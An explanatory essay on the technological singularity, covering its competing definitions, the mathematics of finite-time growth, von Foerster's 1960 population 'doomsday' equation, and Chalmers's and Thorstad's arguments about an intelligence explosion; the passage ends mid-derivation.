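# The technological singularity: whether the concept makes coherent predictions, and the Singularity Paradox about controlling superintelligence

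## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which machine intelligence, or technical progress in general, advances beyond what people can understand or control. Most accounts place it in the 21st century and connect it with superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea has advocates in computer science and philosophy, as well as critics who regard it as careless extrapolation or as religion expressed in technical terms.

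People disagree about whether predictions about the singularity are definite enough to be wrong, and whether they are consistent with each other. They also disagree about the control of superintelligent machines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the name Singularity Paradox to the fear that such a machine would lack the common sense to understand what people mean. People often confuse this with a separate claim, that a superintelligence must be controlled and cannot be. Neither dispute can make much progress until the parties are clear about which singularity they mean, because the word has had more than one meaning almost since it was first used.

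### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word is traced to the mathematician John von Neumann through a secondhand account. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) opens its survey of the field with this remark. The remark combines two ideas that later writers separated, that progress speeds up and that at some point ordinary expectations about human life stop holding. Ulam didn't mention a date or a particular quantity.

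*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a volume of essays by advocates and critics, traces the idea of the singularity, which is older than the term, to the American writer Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed measuring technical progress by how much coal society burned. In 1909 he drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line, and his formulas put the end of the climb at about 2025.

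In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each step speeds up the next. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the phrase "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay, in which he stressed that people cannot foresee what smarter minds will do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership in 2005 with trend curves and a predicted date of 2045.

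None of these uses displaced the others. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) uses the word to mean Good's explosion. Vinge's (2010) notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, begin with the creation of beings who surpass humans in "every intellectual and creative dimension". This claim is about what will exist and does not yet address whether anyone can predict it.

### Three schools and nine definitions

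Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was irritated that people mixed different meanings of the singularity, so he sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster now than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so that a forecaster can say with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil belongs here.
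- The event horizon, or prediction horizon. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and a world with smarter minds in it will differ in kind. On the strong claim, that world is absolutely unpredictable: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's school.
- The intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors and yields superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Good and Yudkowsky himself are the advocates.

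Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is someone who forecasts 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. After the point in the forecast when machines become smarter than people, the forecaster is trying to predict minds superior to his own, which the strong horizon claim rules out. He also keeps the old doubling time, although the strong explosion claim implies that progress would become far faster once such minds took over the research.

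The explosion and horizon schools also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky gives no example. Someone who holds that self-improvement will continue rapidly to the limits of physics is predicting what happens after machines overtake people. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that the machines will keep improving themselves. A believer can avoid these contradictions by keeping only the core claims, but that means giving up the dates and the certainty, which come from the strong claims.

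Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter again in a strong feedback loop |
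| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into being |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Society, or life itself, shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down |
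| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

He too finds three main groups, the same as Yudkowsky's, and he remarks that few people, if any, think the last meaning plausible. But the list contains near opposites. To someone who expects accelerating change without end, a lasting slowdown is bad news for the singularity. To someone who means the inflexion point, the start of the slowdown *is* the singularity. Sandberg reports a model by D. J. LePoire that fits an S-shaped curve to the history of physics and puts the midpoint at 1925, so that in this sense physics had its singularity a century ago. (Yudkowsky had little patience with the inflexion point. He called it a definition from which nothing follows.)

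Evidence about the singularity in one sense may be useless for assessing it in another. Long records of technology, population and output can test accelerating change, but Sandberg thought they could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. He also noted that the field had hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion would work.

### Whether the accounts share a core

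The computer scientist Amnon Eden thinks there is less confusion about the term than there seems to be. Eden and colleagues proposed in 2012 that two features, acceleration and discontinuity, are enough to identify a singularity hypothesis. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence, which he said the earlier definition had taken for granted. In his view, every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century includes accelerating growth in some quantity, the appearance of minds far beyond the human level, and a break in history.

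*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, adopts a more convenient form of the 2012 version, in which a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. Specifying the quantity is the most important requirement, because writers have chosen computations per second per dollar, economic output, energy use, and intelligence, and these need not follow similar growth curves.

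At least one case is awkward for Eden: Sandberg's "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. People are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence far below their own, so they notice little until the machines near the human range, and soon afterwards the machines surpass them. Superintelligence arrives and history plausibly breaks, but only people's impression of the machines has accelerated. Eden's three features also fit two quite different futures, as he says himself. In one, artificial minds surpass people and may endanger them; in the other, people enhance their own minds and become the superintelligence. Two writers can therefore agree on all three features and still predict different events.

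Eden's main example of a dissenter is the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who, in Eden's summary, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that passes through each gram of a system per second. Stars and galaxies generally have values of 0.001 to 100 ergs per second per gram, plants and animals 1,000 to 100,000, and human societies and their machines higher still. The energy rate density of the most complex systems has risen faster and faster over 14 billion years, but Chaisson finds no evidence in his data for a singularity "of singular import or uniqueness".

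Chaisson's own position is milder than Eden's summary of it. He calls the technological singularity apparently "real and oncoming", but he uses the word for any major milestone in evolution, such as the origin of life or of language, and denies only that the next one will matter more than those did. This is a serious objection to calling the singularity a unique break in history. It has little bearing on the intelligence explosion, because energy rate density does not track intelligence. By Chaisson's figures, a modern jet aircraft scores about a hundred times higher than a laptop. He warns that the measure concerns complexity, and admits that his data are too rough to test whether machines will supplant people.

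### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

"Acceleration" covers kinds of growth that behave very differently in the long run, and one equation is enough to separate the main ones:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is the growing quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and c is a positive constant. The exponent p sets how strongly x affects its own growth. In models of technology, x might be the stock of knowledge, which researchers use to find more knowledge.

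If p is 1, growth is exponential. The doubling time stays constant, and x is finite on every date. At 5 per cent a year, x doubles about every 14 years. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and at p = 0 the curve is a straight line. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if p is 2 and x starts out growing at 5 per cent a year, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half, and the infinite series of doublings takes 20 years in total.

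The date follows from a short calculation. Dividing both sides of the equation by x^p and integrating from a starting value x₀ at time zero gives, for p above 1,

x₀^(1−p) − x^(1−p) = (p − 1)·c·t

Because 1 − p is negative, the term x^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as x grows without limit. So x reaches infinity at the time T when the first term alone equals the right-hand side:

T = x₀^(1−p) / ((p − 1)·c)

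The initial growth rate, as a fraction of x per year, is g = c·x₀^(p−1). Substituting it leaves a simpler formula:

T = 1 / ((p − 1)·g)

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Its date depends only on the current growth rate g and the exponent p, and it is so sensitive to p that two forecasters who agree on g can disagree about the date by centuries. With g at 5 per cent, the singularity is 20 years away if p = 2, 40 years if p = 1.5, and 200 years if p = 1.1. If p = 1, there is no singularity.

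In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) applies this to AI. AI improves exponentially while human engineers do the work. Once it equals the engineers, it takes over their job and the exponent p becomes 2. Kendiukhov measures AI's level by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that human intelligence is 100 times higher. AI then catches up in about ten years and reaches infinity some 2.2 years later. He offers these figures only as an illustration. A bigger problem, which he admits, is that we can't tell from present growth whether the explosive phase will come, because today's exponential trend fits any later exponent if the constant is chosen to match. He suggests looking for growth that begins to exceed the exponential trend before AI equals its engineers.

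Even that sign would not be conclusive, because growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If dx/dt = c·x·ln x, doubling times keep shrinking, yet x stays finite at every moment. Sandberg gives another example, in which x never reaches infinity in finite time if it grows at the rate x·(1 + ln x), but does if the rate is x·(1 + (ln x)²). Over a short run of noisy data, these two kinds of growth could be hard to tell apart.

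Nobody in this debate expects to observe an infinite quantity. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, rejected every exponent above 1 because it leads to infinity. They also rejected exponents below 1, which imply that knowledge started from nothing at a definite past date, leaving only p = 1. Sandberg replies that no model of something as complicated as technology has to hold for all time. The theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them to mark the theory's limits. A growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date may likewise describe several decades well, then fail as that date approaches because resources run short or some neglected factor takes over.

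That seems the right reading, and it means that only the part of the curve before T can be tested. Kendiukhov prefers to define the "strong" singularity as the infinity itself, because anything that reaches infinity has passed every threshold anyone might propose. This definition is unambiguous, but he concedes that physical limits rule out the event it describes.

### The black hole is a different idea

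Eden and colleagues trace the word "singularity" more to black holes than to mathematics. At the centre of a black hole, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite or, more accurately, lose their meaning. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre that hides everything inside it from observers outside. Writers who speak of a "prediction horizon" use this boundary as a metaphor for a limit on knowledge.

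Such a limit does not require an infinite quantity. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong player's moves, even though both players are finite. An equation with p above 1 sets no limit on knowledge before its date T, because anyone who has c, p and x₀ can calculate x for any time before then. People who merge the two ideas describe a singularity that is both exactly computable and impossible to foresee. Sandberg complains that merging them also leads readers to assume that every version of the singularity involves a mathematical infinity and to dismiss them all as unphysical.

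### Four questions for a prediction

When Eden and colleagues commissioned their volume, they asked contributors for a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and sent them fifteen questions. Four of those questions are enough to sort the well-known predictions, and Adams's forecast for 2025 shows how to apply them.

1. Which event or quantity does the prediction concern? Adams measured progress by coal and energy, but he also expected history to enter an "Ethereal Phase". Those are different things to look for.
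2. When does it fall due? Adams gave a year, which is more than Ulam's remark offers.
3. What would show it wrong? The world's use of energy did not shoot up without limit in 2025, so as a claim about energy the forecast failed. As a claim about a new phase of history, it is hard to say what failure would have looked like.
4. Is it consistent with the other claims made under the same name? Adams calculated the length of each phase in advance, as a believer in accelerating change would. Anyone who adds that the turning point puts an end to prediction has to stop the curve there, and cannot use it to describe what comes after.

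## The population equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues answered the first three of these questions far better than Adams did. They forecast a single quantity, the number of people alive, and gave a date with a margin of error. A census can show the forecast wrong. It had nothing to do with machines, and they used the word "singularity" only in the mathematical sense. But it is the clearest case of fitting a curve of accelerating change to real data and extrapolating it to infinity.

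### How 24 estimates gave a date

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the usual population model, in which the growth rate is births per head minus deaths per head. Biologists generally assumed that this rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles.

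The three authors, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, thought people were different because they can communicate. Creatures that can't communicate compete with each other, and one creature's gain is more or less another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may form a more versatile coalition that is better at overcoming hazards, in which case the growth rate rises as the population grows.

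They wrote the growth rate as a₀·N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. The population then obeys

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the equation dx/dt = c·x^p again, with p = 1 + 1/k. Since p is above 1 for any positive k, the population reaches infinity at a finite time. The paper calls this time "doomsday".

For data, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit put doomsday at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and k at 0.990, give or take 0.009:

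N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent p is about 2.01, and the typical error of the fit is 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years pass.

The authors emphasized how stable the date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. When they ran the formula backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and they conceded that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

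It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the prediction. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a warning. The article's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on the population growing as it has for two thousand years. The authors also proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold births level with deaths, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half. Yet they wrote "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, and that people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

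### The record since 1960

The article drew protests. *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in 1961 and a reply by the three authors in 1962. According to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and absurd, and the authors stood by their mathematics. The title of their reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", refers to a real distinction between a projection, which works out what happens if a trend continues, and a forecast, which also predicts that the trend will continue.

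According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics also objected that the model took too little account of the practical limits on how fast people can reproduce. They were right. By November 2024, the formula required the world's population to double within a year, which would have been impossible even if every woman alive had a baby in that time.

For a long time, though, the formula did well. The table sets its values beside rounded estimates of the real population.

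| Start of year | Equation, billions | Real population, billions | Yearly growth rate implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For three decades the real population was larger than the equation predicted. According to IBTimes UK, the equation came closer to the real population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections did. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population did not fall below the curve until around 1993.

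The trend had broken well before that. On the curve, the growth rate rises every year, but the real rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent and then fell. By then the population was so far above the curve that it stayed above it until the 1990s. Someone who compared the formula with a head count in 1987 would therefore have thought it was holding, even though a comparison of growth rates would have shown that it had failed.

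With the date weeks away, the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by less than 1 per cent a year. The birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut the paper called for, although nobody built the "peoplo-stat" it proposed for controlling the world's population.

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, argues that the equation failed because it was based on the wrong cause of population growth. It says that growth came from medicine, hygiene and better food, which kept more children alive, and not from people's ability to cooperate, as the equation's authors had thought. This is a little unfair, because their growth rate counts deaths as well as births, and the coalition they described was supposed to overcome the hazards of nature. But the point about deaths does explain why the acceleration had to end.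 Death rates can't fall below zero, so growth can speed up indefinitely only if birth rates keep rising. Instead, parents whose children survived chose to have fewer of them, especially once they had contraception and lived in cities.

### A later start and a date of 2030

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with a much longer record, using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He also explains that the 1960 title used 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko plots 1/N instead of the population N. If the population follows a hyperbola, N = C/(T − t), then 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date T, so T can be read directly off the graph.

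He found four stages. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially and took some 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. It then grew faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693 it switched to a much steeper curve, which soon came very close to a hyperbola and would have reached infinity in 2030. After 2000 the line on his plot bends away from zero.

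Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This fits his explanation, but medicine and farming improved over the same centuries, and the proportionality can't separate their effects from that of fuel.

Yakovenko's date is close to the 1960 one, but his results undercut the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. If the steep hyperbola began only around 1700, both of them lived before it. His fit to the records up to 1700 gives a date eleven centuries later than the one von Foerster and colleagues said could have been guessed.

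The pattern also ended less sharply than his account suggests. His constants give 8.5 billion people for the year 2000, when about 6.1 billion were alive. That gap looks small on a plot of 1/N, because large populations all sit close to zero. The peak of the growth rate in the 1960s is an earlier and clearer sign of the break.

For the future, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that stays finite:

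N = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

The constant τ, which Yakovenko puts at 32 years, keeps the denominator from reaching zero. On this curve the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The forecast already looks doubtful because the world has probably passed 8.23 billion, even on the World Bank figures he uses, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. The population would also have to shrink by about 75 million a year on average after the peak, when only about 60 million people a year die now. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two late. The United Nations expects it in 2084, at 10.3 billion.

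His explanation of why the trend broke is more convincing than his forecast. On a hyperbola, the time a population needs to grow by a given factor shrinks in proportion to the time left before the date. It is 300 years when the date is 300 years away, and 100 years when the date is 100 years away. It can't shrink much below the length of a human life, because people need decades to grow up and raise children.

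### An event to expect, or a trend that has to break

When an extrapolated trend reaches infinity in a year like 2026 or 2030, one can expect something extraordinary to happen then, or take the infinity as proof that the trend will break first.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, take the infinity as proof of a break. Their model is a drop hanging from a tap. As the drop's neck thins, the stress on it increases, which thins it faster, and the equations for this process reach infinity at a definite moment. In reality the neck snaps and the drop falls. They think speculative markets behave the same way, with the break coming slightly before the calculated date. As evidence they cite a warning from June 2005 that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006. House prices peaked early in 2006 and then fell heavily.

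That prediction was right, though they picked the example themselves. But the population growth rate began to fall about sixty years before the date, not "slightly before" it, and no crash followed. Any finite thing that grows along such a curve must eventually leave it, so a forecast of a break is almost certain to come true. Such a forecast is not very informative unless it includes when the break will come and what will follow.

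People who accepted that the population curve had to break disagreed about when it would break and what would follow. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, whose work Yakovenko discusses, expected the population to level off for good. In 1996 he predicted that its yearly increase would peak around 2007. After the peak had happened, he changed the date to 2000.

The date is also less certain than the 1960 margin of 5.5 years suggests. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 using three doomsday dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each gave a decent fit, because a small change in the exponent k made up for the later date. Yakovenko could rule out the two later dates only by adding the data after 2000 and assuming his own formula for the break.

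Other writers have fitted such curves to lists of great turning points, from the origin of the Milky Way through the Cambrian explosion to the emergence of democracy. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives dates of 2029 and 2027 for two of these lists. These dates are weak independent support for the population date, because the people who compile the lists decide what counts as a turning point, and they know far more about recent centuries than about remote ones. If they find about as many turning points in the last thousand years as in the nine thousand before that, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present, and the fitted curve will reach infinity close to the compilers' own time, whenever that is.

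Bellina and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the infinity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. If the population changes in steps, so that each new total is the old total N plus a small multiple of N², the total keeps growing but is finite at every step. People come in generations, so the stepped model is arguably more realistic. Its growth is still faster than exponential, which is what people living through it would notice.

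### Whether slower population growth cancelled the singularity

In his 2019 Slate Star Codex post *1960*, Scott Alexander applies the population story to technology. He calls the post very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Alexander argues that for most of history people lived near subsistence, so better farming produced more people instead of richer ones. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Each cycle was shorter than the last, and the doubling time of the world economy fell on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. It stopped falling around 1960. Couples had begun to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, so extra wealth went into machines rather than population growth, and "tractors can't invent things". In Alexander's view, this cancelled the singularity.

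The 1960 article has no separate equation for technology, but Yakovenko supplies a pair of equations that make the loop exact. Let F stand for knowledge and technology, and let A and B be constants:

dN/dt = F·N / A

dF/dt = N·F / B

Better technology speeds up population growth, and more people speed up technology. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dF/dN = A/B, so F and the population's growth rate, F/A, both rise linearly with N. Once N is large, dN/dt is close to N²/B, which is the explosive case p = 2.

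If N then stops growing, the first equation no longer applies, and the second becomes dF/dt = (N/B)·F with N fixed. F now grows exponentially, so Alexander's cancellation amounts to a change from p = 2 to p = 1.

He thinks AI could reverse it. If money can buy AI systems that do research, wealth can again produce more researchers, N can grow as fast as people can build computers, and the feedback loop resumes. The systems would not have to be much smarter than people. Alexander expects that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the process, but he thinks "things could get very strange" first.

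The historical half of this argument is weak in places. Alexander says an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have found the same early 21st-century date. Yakovenko's date of 3130 contradicts that for population, and the economic figures for those periods are rough. Alexander says the case depends on "eyeballing a lot of graphs" and writing off many outliers, and his graph of income per person leaves out the periods when income fell. He also calls 1960 the last year in which von Foerster's equation held, although the population stayed ahead of the curve until about 1993. This mistake barely affects his argument, which requires only that the growth rate stopped rising, as it did in the 1960s.

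A different objection is that more researchers may not produce faster progress. *The Singularity is not coming*, an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that the resources going into science have grown exponentially while progress has been roughly linear, because each field gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. His examples are quantum physics, where he thinks people had made all the big discoveries by 1930, and computer science, where computers had become a million times faster since 1960 but the library of algorithms only a few times better. Nobody has a good unit for measuring that kind of improvement, so the claim that progress is linear is mostly an impression. If he is right that problems keep getting harder, adding researchers does not guarantee acceleration, though Alexander's loop could still work if AI researchers multiply faster than the problems get harder.

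One of Alexander's first commenters pointed out that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough. He replied that if one AI system doubles a scientist's output, a second one will not triple it, so this help speeds up research only once. For the loop to restart, spending more on AI has to keep speeding up research without being limited by the number of human scientists.

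## Good's intelligence explosion and the returns to AI research

I. J. Good's argument meets Alexander's condition, because machines take over the design of machines and the number of human scientists stops mattering. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

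A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers addresses this gap by supposing that people built the machine, which means it is no better than the best machine people can build. Because it designs better than people do, it can improve on that best machine, and therefore on itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on.

This reasoning doesn't establish how big the improvements are. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, the next is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the human designers. An explosion therefore depends on how much extra intelligence results when a mind works on improving minds. Yudkowsky later called this the growth rate of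 "cognitive reinvestment".

### Chalmers's three premises

In 2010 Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of premises that an opponent could deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

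1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most advocates expected. Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

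Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that behaved like a superintelligence would still transform the world.

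Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how people create AI. Programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved, so people who create AI by either method can soon create more intelligent AI. Chalmers calls such methods extendible. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, he notes, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original, though fast copies might help researchers find another method.

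Premise 3 is a stricter form of Good's argument. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, the gains compound. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, 49 steps of 10 per cent are enough.

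Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He also offers a version that does not mention intelligence. It requires a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about, such as the ability to do science.

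He then lists what could prevent an explosion.

- Structural obstacles: intelligence may have a ceiling close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains may shrink with each generation.
- Correlation obstacles: the capacity that feeds on itself may grow without bringing other useful abilities with it.
- Manifestation obstacles: people or machines may have the ability to continue but not use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, unwillingness or active prevention.

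Only manifestation obstacles count as defeaters, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if the word covered anything that might stop an explosion. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation or active opposition. When the subject came up during his visit to the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI, since doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

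Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of the structural obstacles. He answers that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This example is weak support for the proportionality thesis, on which premise 3 rests. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on that thesis.

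### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad takes up the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only the assumptions about growth. He makes two fair criticisms of the Turing example. It is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that gains will hold up over a long series. Using it also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

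Thorstad's wider case has five parts. The first concerns the burden of proof. The claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Even exponential growth may be too slow, because at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author have written a reply, which the co-author introduces in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They defend both a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis, but argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety.

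Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find, as Chollet also argued about science in general. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder regardless of who works on them.

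These figures show that each discovery takes more effort, but discoveries can still arrive faster if effort grows quickly enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about progress in general. Effort didn't keep up in agriculture, where developed countries raised research spending by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but companies added enough labour and money to sustain Moore's law. In an intelligence explosion, progress itself would supply the extra effort, so this objection can't be decided without measuring how fast the difficulty rises.

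His third objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. That limit would prevent an explosion, but a tenfold speed-up is still a large change. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if AI made AI research ten times faster and did nothing else, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

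Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but doubts that human brains are close to them. They therefore disagree about how far growth can go before it stops. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below the limits of physics, including the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

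The fifth objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

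Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this objection. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Thorstad is right to ask advocates to name the scale they are using, since nobody has shown which one measures intelligence. But a linear trend in Elo isn't evidence against their view.

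### The threshold

Economists have an equation for the race between rising effort and rising difficulty. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and for AI it reads, leaving out a constant:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, so if A doubles, a given level of performance needs half as much computing power. R is research effort. β, which is above zero, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

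If R stays fixed, A grows with an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) which found that progress in software and AI algorithms doesn't sustain its own acceleration without another feedback loop.

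AI researchers supply such a loop. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R is K·A, where K is the supply of chips. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = K^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

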